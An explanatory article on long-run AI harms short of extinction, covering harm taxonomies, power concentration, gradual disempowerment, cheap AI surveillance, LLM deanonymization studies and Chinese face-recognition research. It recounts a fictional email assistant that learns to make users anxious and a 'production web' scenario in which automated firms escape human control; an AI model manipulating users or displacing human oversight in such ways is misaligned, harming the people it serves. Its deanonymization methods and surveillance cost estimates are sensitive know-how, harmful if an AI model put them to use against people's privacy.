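# Long-run harms from advanced AI short of extinction: surveillance, concentrated power and social decline

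## What counts as a long-run harm short of extinction

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets machines do things that once required a person, such as recognising faces, translating, writing, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Debate about its gravest dangers often centres on human extinction. The computer scientists Critch and Russell noted in *TASRA* (2023) that most research papers on dangers to whole societies had studied a single "misaligned" system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. But advanced AI could also make life worse for a long time without causing extinction. Governments could track whole populations at little cost, a few companies or officials could gain power that nobody can check, and people could slowly lose knowledge, skills and relationships that they rely on.

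A long-run harm is one that lasts for decades or longer because the conditions that produce it persist. It may be mild in any given year, and it may eventually end.

### Size, reach, duration and reversibility

Four properties of a harm are easily confused: how badly it hurts each person, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether people could undo it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and cut more than a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market within minutes, but people stepped in and reversed the loss. By contrast, Critch and Russell point out that nobody notices the lead in a single meal, yet small doses slowly build up and cause mental health problems, which take regulation to prevent.

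A long-lasting harm may also be reversible. It can persist even though everybody knows how to end it, because the people able to end it profit from it or cannot agree on when to act. The fossil fuel industry, for example, is very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom rated risks by scope, intensity and probability, and treated recovery as part of intensity. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" one destroys or irreversibly cripples its targets. For slow harms, it helps to consider duration separately, because how long a harm lasts can matter more than how intense it is.

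Suppose a harm has the same chance, r, of ending each year, and let D be its expected duration in years. The harm lasts at least one year. With probability 1 − r it then continues, and its expected remaining duration is still D. So D = 1 + (1 − r)D, which gives D = 1/r. If the harm does h units of damage a year, the expected total is h/r.

A mild policy that is hard to end can do more damage in the long run than a harsh one that is easier to end. For example, a harsh policy that does 2 units of damage a year and has a 20% yearly chance of ending lasts 5 years on average and does 10 units of damage in all. A mild policy that does 0.5 units a year and has a 1% yearly chance of ending lasts 100 years on average and does 50 units. The mild policy does a quarter as much damage per year but five times as much over its expected life. After ten years, the harsh policy has about an 11% chance of still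 being in force, compared with 90% for the mild one.

The totals depend heavily on r, which is hard to estimate. If the mild policy's yearly chance of ending is 2% rather than 1%, its total drops from 50 to 25. Ten years of observation would hardly settle which figure is right, since the policy has an 82% chance of surviving the decade at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower. The totals also depend on how much weight distant years deserve. If each year's damage counts 3% less than the year before's, the two policies' totals become roughly 9 and 13, which removes most of the gap between them.

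The value of r can also change over time. It can rise as societies learn and pass laws, or fall as people who profit from an arrangement keep working to protect it. Entrenchment, which many authors call "lock-in", is the process by which an arrangement becomes hard to contest or reverse.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

How to end a harm depends on how it arose. Discussions of AI risk long divided causes into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use a system unethically, for example to make fake video for political disruption. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal because both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain. A technology can also do damage when it works as designed and nobody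 abuses it, by changing the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. They call this view the structural perspective.

Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to cause and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

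"Misuse" or "accident" describes a harm well if the risk would have dropped sharply had the person nearest to it been kinder or more careful. If the risk would have stayed about the same, because others under the same pressures would have done the same thing, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their examples include monopoly, if AI favours large firms; job losses, if employers come to prefer machines to workers; and the erosion of privacy, if personal data become easier to collect and sell.

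Real cases mix the three categories. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The crash can fairly be called both an accident and a product of competition. The structural perspective therefore works better as a further question about any harm than as a third category. But every event has some background of incentives, so calling a harm "structural" explains little without naming the incentive and giving a reason to think that changing it would lower the risk.

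### How researchers sort the harms

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, sorted effects by the part of life that AI changes. They looked for impacts that many future generations would feel, with 100 years as a suggested threshold, which is stricter than "decades". An impact qualified if it changed the odds of a global catastrophe or of extinction, fixed important features of the world in place for an extremely long time, or otherwise altered how good the world would be at every later point. They found five areas, each with possible gains and losses:

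- Science: AI could speed up work on disease and ageing. It could equally speed up work on dangerous pathogens and leave regulators further behind.
- Cooperation and conflict: better translation and tools for making commitments might help states to agree, while automated military decisions could escalate a crisis by mistake.
- Power and inequality: growth could reduce poverty. But firms with the most data, computing power and talent build better products, win more of the market and so acquire still more of all three.
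- Epistemic processes, meaning the ways a society produces, spreads and evaluates information: AI can support early warnings of epidemics, and it can also produce persuasive falsehoods in bulk.
- The values that steer the future: people might escape some of the competitive pressures that have shaped history, or might hand decisions to systems with the wrong goals.

Clarke and Whittlestone had particular trouble finding literature on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way.

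Critch and Russell sorted by accountability, with a method from safety engineering. A fault tree has at its root the failure that engineers want to avoid, and each branch tests a condition. As long as the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the end points do too. Their root is harm from AI on the scale of a society, and five questions about the technology's creators lead to six types:

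1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference.
5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, it is criminal weaponisation; if so, state weaponisation.

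Several of the invented stories that accompany the tree in *TASRA* describe slow social damage. In one, an email assistant learns from which of its suggested replies users choose to send. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about the other person, so it offers more such advice, and after some years much of the population has become anxious and distrustful. The assistant's creators did not intend this, and the story illustrates the category "worse than expected". Critch and Russell concede that a scheme can cover every case without being useful, and give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

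A third group of researchers reviewed the literature for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), narrowing 1,781 documents to 86 and drawing out 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. Systemic risk here means a risk that arises from how AI interacts with society as a whole and that nobody can trace to one faulty system. The taxonomy adopts the wording of the EU's AI Act, but the Act's legal definition is narrower and ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to the taxonomy, such risks usually build up gradually, like climate change. Its list comes from a rapid review of what academics discuss and does not assess how plausible any item is. Expert rankings of the risks are separate evidence.

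One real case shows how differently the schemes cut. China has used face recognition to watch Uighurs and other minorities.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Where the case falls |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Kind of cause | Misuse by officials, with a structural part: watching has become cheap |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Area of life | Power and inequality |
| Critch and Russell | Creators' identity and intentions | State weaponisation, or wilful indifference by a firm that sells the software only for profit |
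| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Kind of damage, with sources listed separately | Fundamental rights or power; the source is surveillance capabilities |

None of the four classifies harms mainly by how long they last. The 2024 taxonomy has a category for "irreversible change", but lists it as a separate topic alongside "power" and "democracy", even though a loss of democracy could be either reversible or irreversible.

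### Whether a permanent tyranny is a catastrophe

Some writers count certain harms that leave people alive as catastrophes, so they would dispute the label "non-catastrophic" for everything short of extinction. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He writes that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A repressive world government that stayed stable permanently would be an existential disaster, even if nobody died, and he mentions advanced surveillance as one means by which a world government might withstand revolt. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. An EA Forum entry on dystopia reports that he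 further divides such dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living under them want them. A structural cause could produce the kind that nobody wants.

Other authors use "catastrophe" more narrowly, for acute disasters and above all for mass death. Clarke and Whittlestone illustrate a global catastrophe with a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people, and list a very long-lived totalitarian regime under a different heading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts gradual, permanent disempowerment on a separate probability branch from the catastrophe it models, and reserves "extinction risk" for the biological end of the species. But it also holds that deaths alone cannot measure an outcome's severity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, criticizes definitions that cover only extinction.

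Much of this dispute is about words. The substantive part is about permanence, which has to be forecast. Bostrom's category covers only harms whose chance of ending stays close to zero indefinitely, but people nine years into a tyranny cannot observe whether it will end the next year or last forever. "Short of extinction" is the safer phrase because it leaves open how bad the surviving world is.

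A milder harm can also matter because of what it leads to. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely or weakens the response to it, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to AI. For example, distrust of public health advice during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that a society handles the next emergency worse once it has stopped believing its experts.

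### Where power concentration becomes extreme

A usable dividing line needs tests that people can apply before history has settled the matter. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, propose one for power, which they define, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability of an actor to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is a shift of economic, political, military or informational power towards fewer people or organisations. It becomes extreme, on their definition, when three things hold together:

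- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power.
- They use it to disempower a majority of people severely.
- The result becomes structurally entrenched, a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

A case that fails any one of these criteria does not count. A company may earn monopoly profits from AI while its customers can still vote, change jobs and take it to court. A government may use AI to repress its critics and then fall. A dictatorship confined to one country probably would not count either, since Stead and Hobbs mean global disempowerment. Nor does today's world count. The figures in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* show that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that three men together own around $1 trillion. But they also show that over two billion people live in electoral democracies,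 no country produces more than a quarter of world output and no company produces even 1%.

Harms below the threshold can still be serious. Stead and Hobbs themselves say that repressive regimes and severe inequality already lead to severe harm and death. A moderate concentration of power that lasts a century can do more damage than a drastic one that collapses in five years.

Their definition also requires that somebody gains. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, does not require this. Critch and Russell describe one such scenario, the "production web". Companies automate their management because it is profitable, and automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, until a closed circle of industries runs without human input. For a long time, goods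 get cheaper and life improves in almost every country. By the time the web becomes harmful, people depend on it too much to switch it off.

### Surveillance, power and social decline

The harms fall into three kinds. Surveillance covers the harms that arise when AI makes people easier to watch. Concentrated power covers the economy, politics and armed force. Social decline covers the weakening of shared knowledge, of skills and judgement, and of relationships. These harms can worsen one another. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that a ruling group could use AI to find and suppress its opponents and so keep its power for longer. A public that trusts no source of information would find it harder to organise against such a group.

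Each family also has benefits, often from the same tools. AI monitoring of the riskiest biotechnology laboratories could let groups prove to one another that they work safely. Patients with no specialist nearby could get expert judgement from a system that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms more accurately than radiologists do. Health authorities have used machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid-19 would spread, which gave them more time to plan.

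## How AI lowers the cost of watching people

To watch people, a government or company must collect data, link the records that belong to each person, identify that person, interpret what they say and do, and act on the result. Each step used to take scarce labour or skill, so even states that wanted to watch everybody closely could not. AI has made some of these steps far cheaper but has barely changed the cost of others.

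### Collecting data

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, gathered information by hand. Its officers inspected mail, eavesdropped on critics and broke into their apartments, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. People now leave records of much of what they do through phones, payments and social media, and companies sell those records. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle says of capabilities once associated with spy agencies that "you can now just buy" them. The journalist Jason Koebler calls such purchases a way to get around warrant requirements.

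AI has done less to expand data collection than phones and data brokers have. Its main effect is indirect, because it makes it worthwhile to collect data that people would not have time to read. It could also give watchers access to private conversations that data brokers don't sell. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines hundreds of AI-run accounts that build up a posting history over months and then join protesters' private chat groups. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology for it exists. Encryption, warrants and conversations held away from devices still limit what a watcher can collect.

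### Linking records

Records about one person usually sit in separate databases, under different ID numbers and spellings of the name, and linking them used to take specialists. In 2008, the computer scientists Narayanan and Shmatikov matched "anonymous" film ratings released by Netflix to named public profiles on another site. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave a similar task to AI agents, which are language models (the systems behind chatbots) that can use tools and work through many steps. They took 1,000 Netflix users, copied a few ratings from each user's history, blurred the scores and dates, and asked the agents to match each set of ratings to one of the 1,000 records.

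Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the older method. Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, so the gain depended on the model. But both agents worked from plain-language instructions, while the older method needed rules and thresholds that experts had designed for this kind of data.

US immigration enforcement is one example of linking government records. *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* notes that the tax agency made a formal information-sharing agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in April 2025. The Migration Policy Institute reports that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, sought home addresses, work addresses and immigration status from other agencies. DOGE also announced an overhaul of the database that officials use to check the immigration status of benefit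 applicants.

ICE's main contractor for this work is the data analytics company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a Palantir tool that maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and scores how likely the person's current address is to be correct. Fortune (2026) reports that ELITE takes in data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other government databases. It also reports a $30 million contract, running through 2027, for a Palantir platform called ImmigrationOS.

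Federal agencies legally buy bulk datasets that add to what the government already holds. Ball explains that a person who has used a social media account even once to log in to a delivery service may have tied that account to a real name and home address. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes that two contractors, Palantir and Babel Street, combine public and nonpublic information about Americans, including their precise locations. Epstein writes as a campaigner for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. The public evidence is stronger for the government databases than for the purchased data.

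Courts can limit linking, with difficulty. In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, let Medicaid officials give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January the officials sent far more. One file covered millions of people, including many in the country legally, and another included US citizens. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) recounts what followed:

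- ICE passed the file on millions of people to Palantir.
- Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete what it should not have had.
- Medicaid officials then sent ICE the same file again by mistake.
- ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely and found half a dozen users who still had the old one. An ICE section chief acknowledged that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version.

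Palantir told NPR that it had purged the file. ELITE's map and dossiers do not need a language model, and conventional database work can cause a lot of harm. Language models add the ability to link records that have no shared ID number or tidy columns, such as a forum account and a CV.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Face recognition, which Chinese authorities buy on a large scale, can identify a stranger in the street. Language models can identify people who write online under invented names, whose anonymity has depended mainly on the hours an investigator would need to piece together clues such as a home town, a job and a hobby.

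Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much of that protection remains. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to name each person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

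These users had never hidden who they were, so they probably gave away more than a cautious person would. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for that reason. They argue that the low rate of wrong names should carry over better to other people, because there is no reason an agent that can decline to answer would guess wrongly about them more often.

A second experiment tested the system at scale by having it match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system shortlisted accounts with similar summaries, picked the most likely one and had a stronger model check it. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matches. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. With 90% of answers right, the share of matches found fell only slowly as the pool grew,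 from 68% among 1,000 accounts to 55% among 89,000. Extending that trend to a million accounts gives a rough guess of about 45%.

People who post more are much easier to identify. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of people whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more, with 90% of its answers correct.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews around facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. For six configurations, 89–97% of the names the model marked as high-confidence were right, so an attacker could avoid most errors by keeping only those names, without checking them. But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews released by the AI company Anthropic,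 they could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. Although they may have been unable to verify some correct identifications, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48% to the risk for an ordinary participant.

Search histories may be more revealing than interviews. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests from the search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. An AI agent with web access identified 10 of the users by names that the researchers could corroborate. Naming a user ties that person to every search in the history, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis.

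The simplest defences are weak. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them. Telling the model to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its search. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) had a language model rewrite the identifying details, which led to fewer identifications than the other methods they tried, not counting those with formal privacy guarantees. This helps an organisation that is about to publish interviews, but not someone who already has ten years of posts online.

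### Why interpretation was the bottleneck

Surveillance data about a person is useless until somebody reads it. After the leaks by the contractor Edward Snowden in 2013, the US National Security Agency struggled to show Congress what its mass data collection had achieved. Ball, who worked on the original reporting, writes that the agency could point to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. It was collecting more data than it could analyse. For the same reason, nobody watches the footage from many of London's cameras.

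The Stasi relied on people to carry out surveillance in East Germany. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so that was about one person in 57, although some of the full-time staff were guards and criminal investigators rather than watchers. The same ratio in a country of 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, would take 5.8 million people.

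Human clerks could not read everything that the people of a large country write and say. Suppose each person produces 10,000 words a day in messages, posts and transcribed calls. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes for one person's day and gets through 12 people in an eight-hour shift. Doing this for 330 million people would take 27.5 million clerks working every day.

A language model does the same reading for very little. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and 10,000 English words make about 13,000 tokens. In November 2026 three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember) each cost $0.10 per million tokens of input, according to the programmer Willison (2026), who tracks these prices. So:

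- 13,000 tokens a day × 365 days ≈ 4.75 million tokens per person per year
- 4.75 million tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $0.47 per person per year
- $0.47 × 330 million people ≈ $157 million per year

That is about five times the value of the ImmigrationOS contract. The total depends on what the operator wants. Writing a 100-word note on every person every day adds about $8 million, at $0.50 per million output tokens. Reading each day together with the previous six, to give the model some context, multiplies the input cost by seven, to about $1.1 billion. The most capable models cost $8 per million input tokens, which would raise the basic cost to $12.5 billion. A sensible operator would have a small model read everything and send only the unusual cases to a large one.

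The calculation leaves out most of what a real system would need. Someone has to obtain the data, which may take a law, a purchase or a break-in. Storing it costs money, calls have to be transcribed, and video takes far more computing than text. People have to check the flags and act on them. The reading may also be inaccurate, since even human outsiders misunderstand slang, irony and private jokes. But the cost of reading no longer gives a rich state a reason to leave anyone out.

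### False alarms

Suppose police screen 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The system detects 99% of real targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It flags 99 of the 100 plotters, but also about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people, so only 9% of its flags are right. If π is the share of real targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

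When π is very small, the result depends almost entirely on f. The figures in the last column below are for a system that screens everyone every day and makes its errors independently.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Innocent people flagged at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% | 3.6% |
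| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% | 0.4% |

Real errors are correlated. A system that misreads someone's dialect or job once will probably do so again, so fewer people would come under suspicion than the last column shows, but the same people would be suspected repeatedly.

An operator can also reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. Lermen and colleagues estimated how their method would perform if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, the same ratio as in the police example. It could still identify about 9% of the accounts that had a match, with 90% of its answers correct, by giving no answer in doubtful cases. A government that wants to frighten its critics might be satisfied with identifying one in eleven of them, even though police who missed 91% of plotters would have failed.

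Surveillance therefore harms bystanders when it is inaccurate and dissenters when it is accurate. Ball notes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it does not work as intended. The standard example is an innocent person whom the system wrongly flags. That criticism weakens as the false-alarm rate falls, and it was never much help to a journalist's source or a protest organiser. Flagging them would be correct by the operator's standards, because "target" in the formula means whoever the operator is looking for.

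### Acting on the result

Epstein's argument that automation frees the government from the limits of its headcount is fair for monitoring but too strong for enforcement, because arrests still take officers, vehicles, cells and courts. Software can help a limited force decide where to go. ICE, for example, uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

Some penalties, such as revoking a visa, stopping a benefit or issuing a fine, can be carried out by changing a database entry, with no officer at the door. Epstein reports that the State Department already uses technology similar to ELITE to pick out visa holders in a programme known as "catch and revoke". Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts systems that notice littering or jaywalking, tie it to the person's official record and impose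 the fine immediately, much as speed cameras do for speeding. But speed cameras work partly because speeding is easy to measure, and violations of most other laws are harder to measure. Appeals also take human time, at least where people have a right to appeal.

### Chilling effects

Surveillance can change behaviour even when no penalty follows. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or association because they think someone is watching them. It depends on what they believe about the surveillance, regardless of what the system can actually do.

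Snowden's revelations in June 2013 provided a natural experiment. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after that month. Views fell by an average of 19.5%, according to a Wikimedia Foundation presentation. Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms also fell, in data from 41 countries. These studies have the advantage of measuring what people actually did. But they lacked random assignment, so other events that summer may explain part of the drop.

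Randomised experiments find smaller effects. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt contained a news article on a sensitive topic, and a random 70% of the time the article mentioned data tracking. Both versions of one article covered abortion bans in US states, but only the surveillance version mentioned women deleting period-tracking apps. After reading the surveillance versions, participants rated their comfort with sharing an opinion online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable were 13% lower for searching for information on the topic and 23% lower for disclosing personal information.

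Whether such effects build up matters more for long-run harm, but the study provides less evidence about this. People who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. This was a weak test because most participants happened to receive a similar share of those articles. Comfort with sharing opinions also rose slightly over the six weeks.

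Being watched carries more risk in an authoritarian state. Karpa (2025), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded about a third of them, chosen at random, that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder raised refusals to answer sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of around 30%. Most of the effect came from a question about whether protest is justified. The rise was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. Promising another group that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference, which suggests that caution is easier to create than to remove, though the promise may just have been less vivid than the threat.

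Other studies find no chilling effect, or a more complicated one. Festic and colleagues summarise a two-wave survey of 504 people in Hong Kong by Mak and colleagues, which found no direct chilling of political expression on Facebook after the national security law. The government's opponents feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and became more politically engaged.

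People may also avoid services they need. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* cites a survey in which 9.6% of adults in immigrant families with children said that they or a relative had avoided Medicaid or the related children's programme for fear of harming a future application for permanent residence. That fear came from a rule on who qualifies for residence, not from surveillance. Now that ICE has received Medicaid records, families have a second reason to stay away. The states suing over the transfers told the court that each new violation makes it harder to assure patients that their records are confidential.

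## Whether surveillance helps governments stay in power

Cheap surveillance that frightens many people into silence does not necessarily make a government harder to remove. If surveillance does help rulers stay in office, it may last a long time, because they can keep it running. The most detailed evidence comes from China, where police in different places bought face recognition at different times, so economists could compare the results.

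### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of records:

- Unrest: 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports worldwide.
- Purchases: almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between security agencies and face recognition companies. One police contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.
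- Software: the products that Chinese face recognition companies had registered with the government. The economists identified 7,837 such companies.

The study compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so the police seem to have reacted to unrest rather than anticipated it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs.

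A fast-growing city might have both more protest and more money for police technology. The economists therefore used weather as a source of unrest that policy did not cause. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, for combinations that predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest due to these conditions increased police purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, much closer to the estimate from the simple comparison.

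### Whether police AI reduces unrest

It would be misleading to compare unrest in places with a lot of police AI and places with little, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, the economists asked whether protest-friendly weather stirred up less unrest where police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather),

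while allowing for lasting differences between prefectures and for events that affected the whole country in a given quarter. Here "AI" is everything the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather would lead one to expect. Each variable is measured in standard deviations.

The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-unit rise in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but where police had built up both AI and cameras, the weather's effect fell by more than half.

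The estimate of c is fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 10% or the 5% level, depending on which local conditions the economists adjusted for.

Prefectures that buy AI may also be better governed, and good government could reduce unrest. As a placebo test, the economists replaced police AI with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. If good government were the explanation, this AI should have had a similar effect, but the estimate of c shrank to −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test supports their interpretation but is not conclusive, because the gap between the two estimates is uncertain. It is about 0.18, with a standard error of roughly 0.12 if the estimates are independent.

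Censors may keep some protests out of the news, so if the prefectures with more police AI also had better censors, some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest and that counts of unrest from Radio Free Asia are very similar. The results also hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These checks make it unlikely that censorship explains the whole effect.

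A drop in local unrest also does not show that a government kept power it would otherwise have lost. The Communist Party ruled throughout the period, so the data cannot show whether AI changed its chances of staying in power. The economists say they do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI.

### From police contracts to better software

Political control can in turn improve the technology. Beraja and colleagues followed companies whose first government contract came from police or other security agencies in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years these companies had produced about 10 more software products than companies without a contract, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A police contract brings revenue and can bring access to government data, such as street video. The company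 can also use this data to develop commercial products.

The economists also compared police contractors with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in similarly restive places. The police contractors still increased their output by nearly 10 products more than the others. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to 4 products and was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may go too far, because a contract helps a company partly through its value. Police contractors also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though only about 1% of them exported at all.

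These findings form a loop. After people protest, the local police buy face recognition. The technology makes later protests less likely, and the contract gives the supplier money and data to build better products, which police and foreign governments can then buy.

The loop may weaken itself, because police buy more surveillance technology after unrest and have less reason to buy it once they have prevented unrest. Autocracy can also discourage innovation, for example when entrepreneurs fear the state will seize a successful company. For that reason, Beraja and colleagues do not regard the combination of secure autocracy and rapid innovation as inevitable.

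### Exports to other governments

Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, compiled an index of surveillance technology in 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The Associated Press, in *Researchers* (2019), reported that at least 75 of them, including the United States and France, were using AI for surveillance, according to public records and media reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* explains that the index does not distinguish between legitimate and unlawful uses. The trade publication IPVM, in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, objects that AI video surveillance is far more widely available than the index suggests.

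For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues started with the index's 1,300 sources, only 313 of which documented a trade deal. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies in those sources, and of others from a financial database listing 2,878 surveillance AI companies. The 2025 version of their study counts 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

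Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 1.6 surveillance AI deals with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Democracies tend to be richer and to buy more advanced technology, so the economists also compared surveillance AI with products such as robots and genomic equipment. Relative to its exports of those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports had no such skew. American companies may announce fewer of their sales to autocracies, but that would not explain the pattern within China's exports.

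Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese company in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The economists found no such rise among mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were looking for means of control. But annual data cannot show whether a deal came before or after that year's unrest. A signed deal also does not prove that the buyer installed the system, or used it against critics rather than criminals.

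Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both may result from a government's decision to tighten its control, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. Imports from the United States had a similar, though less certain, association with worsening elections, which fits a common cause.

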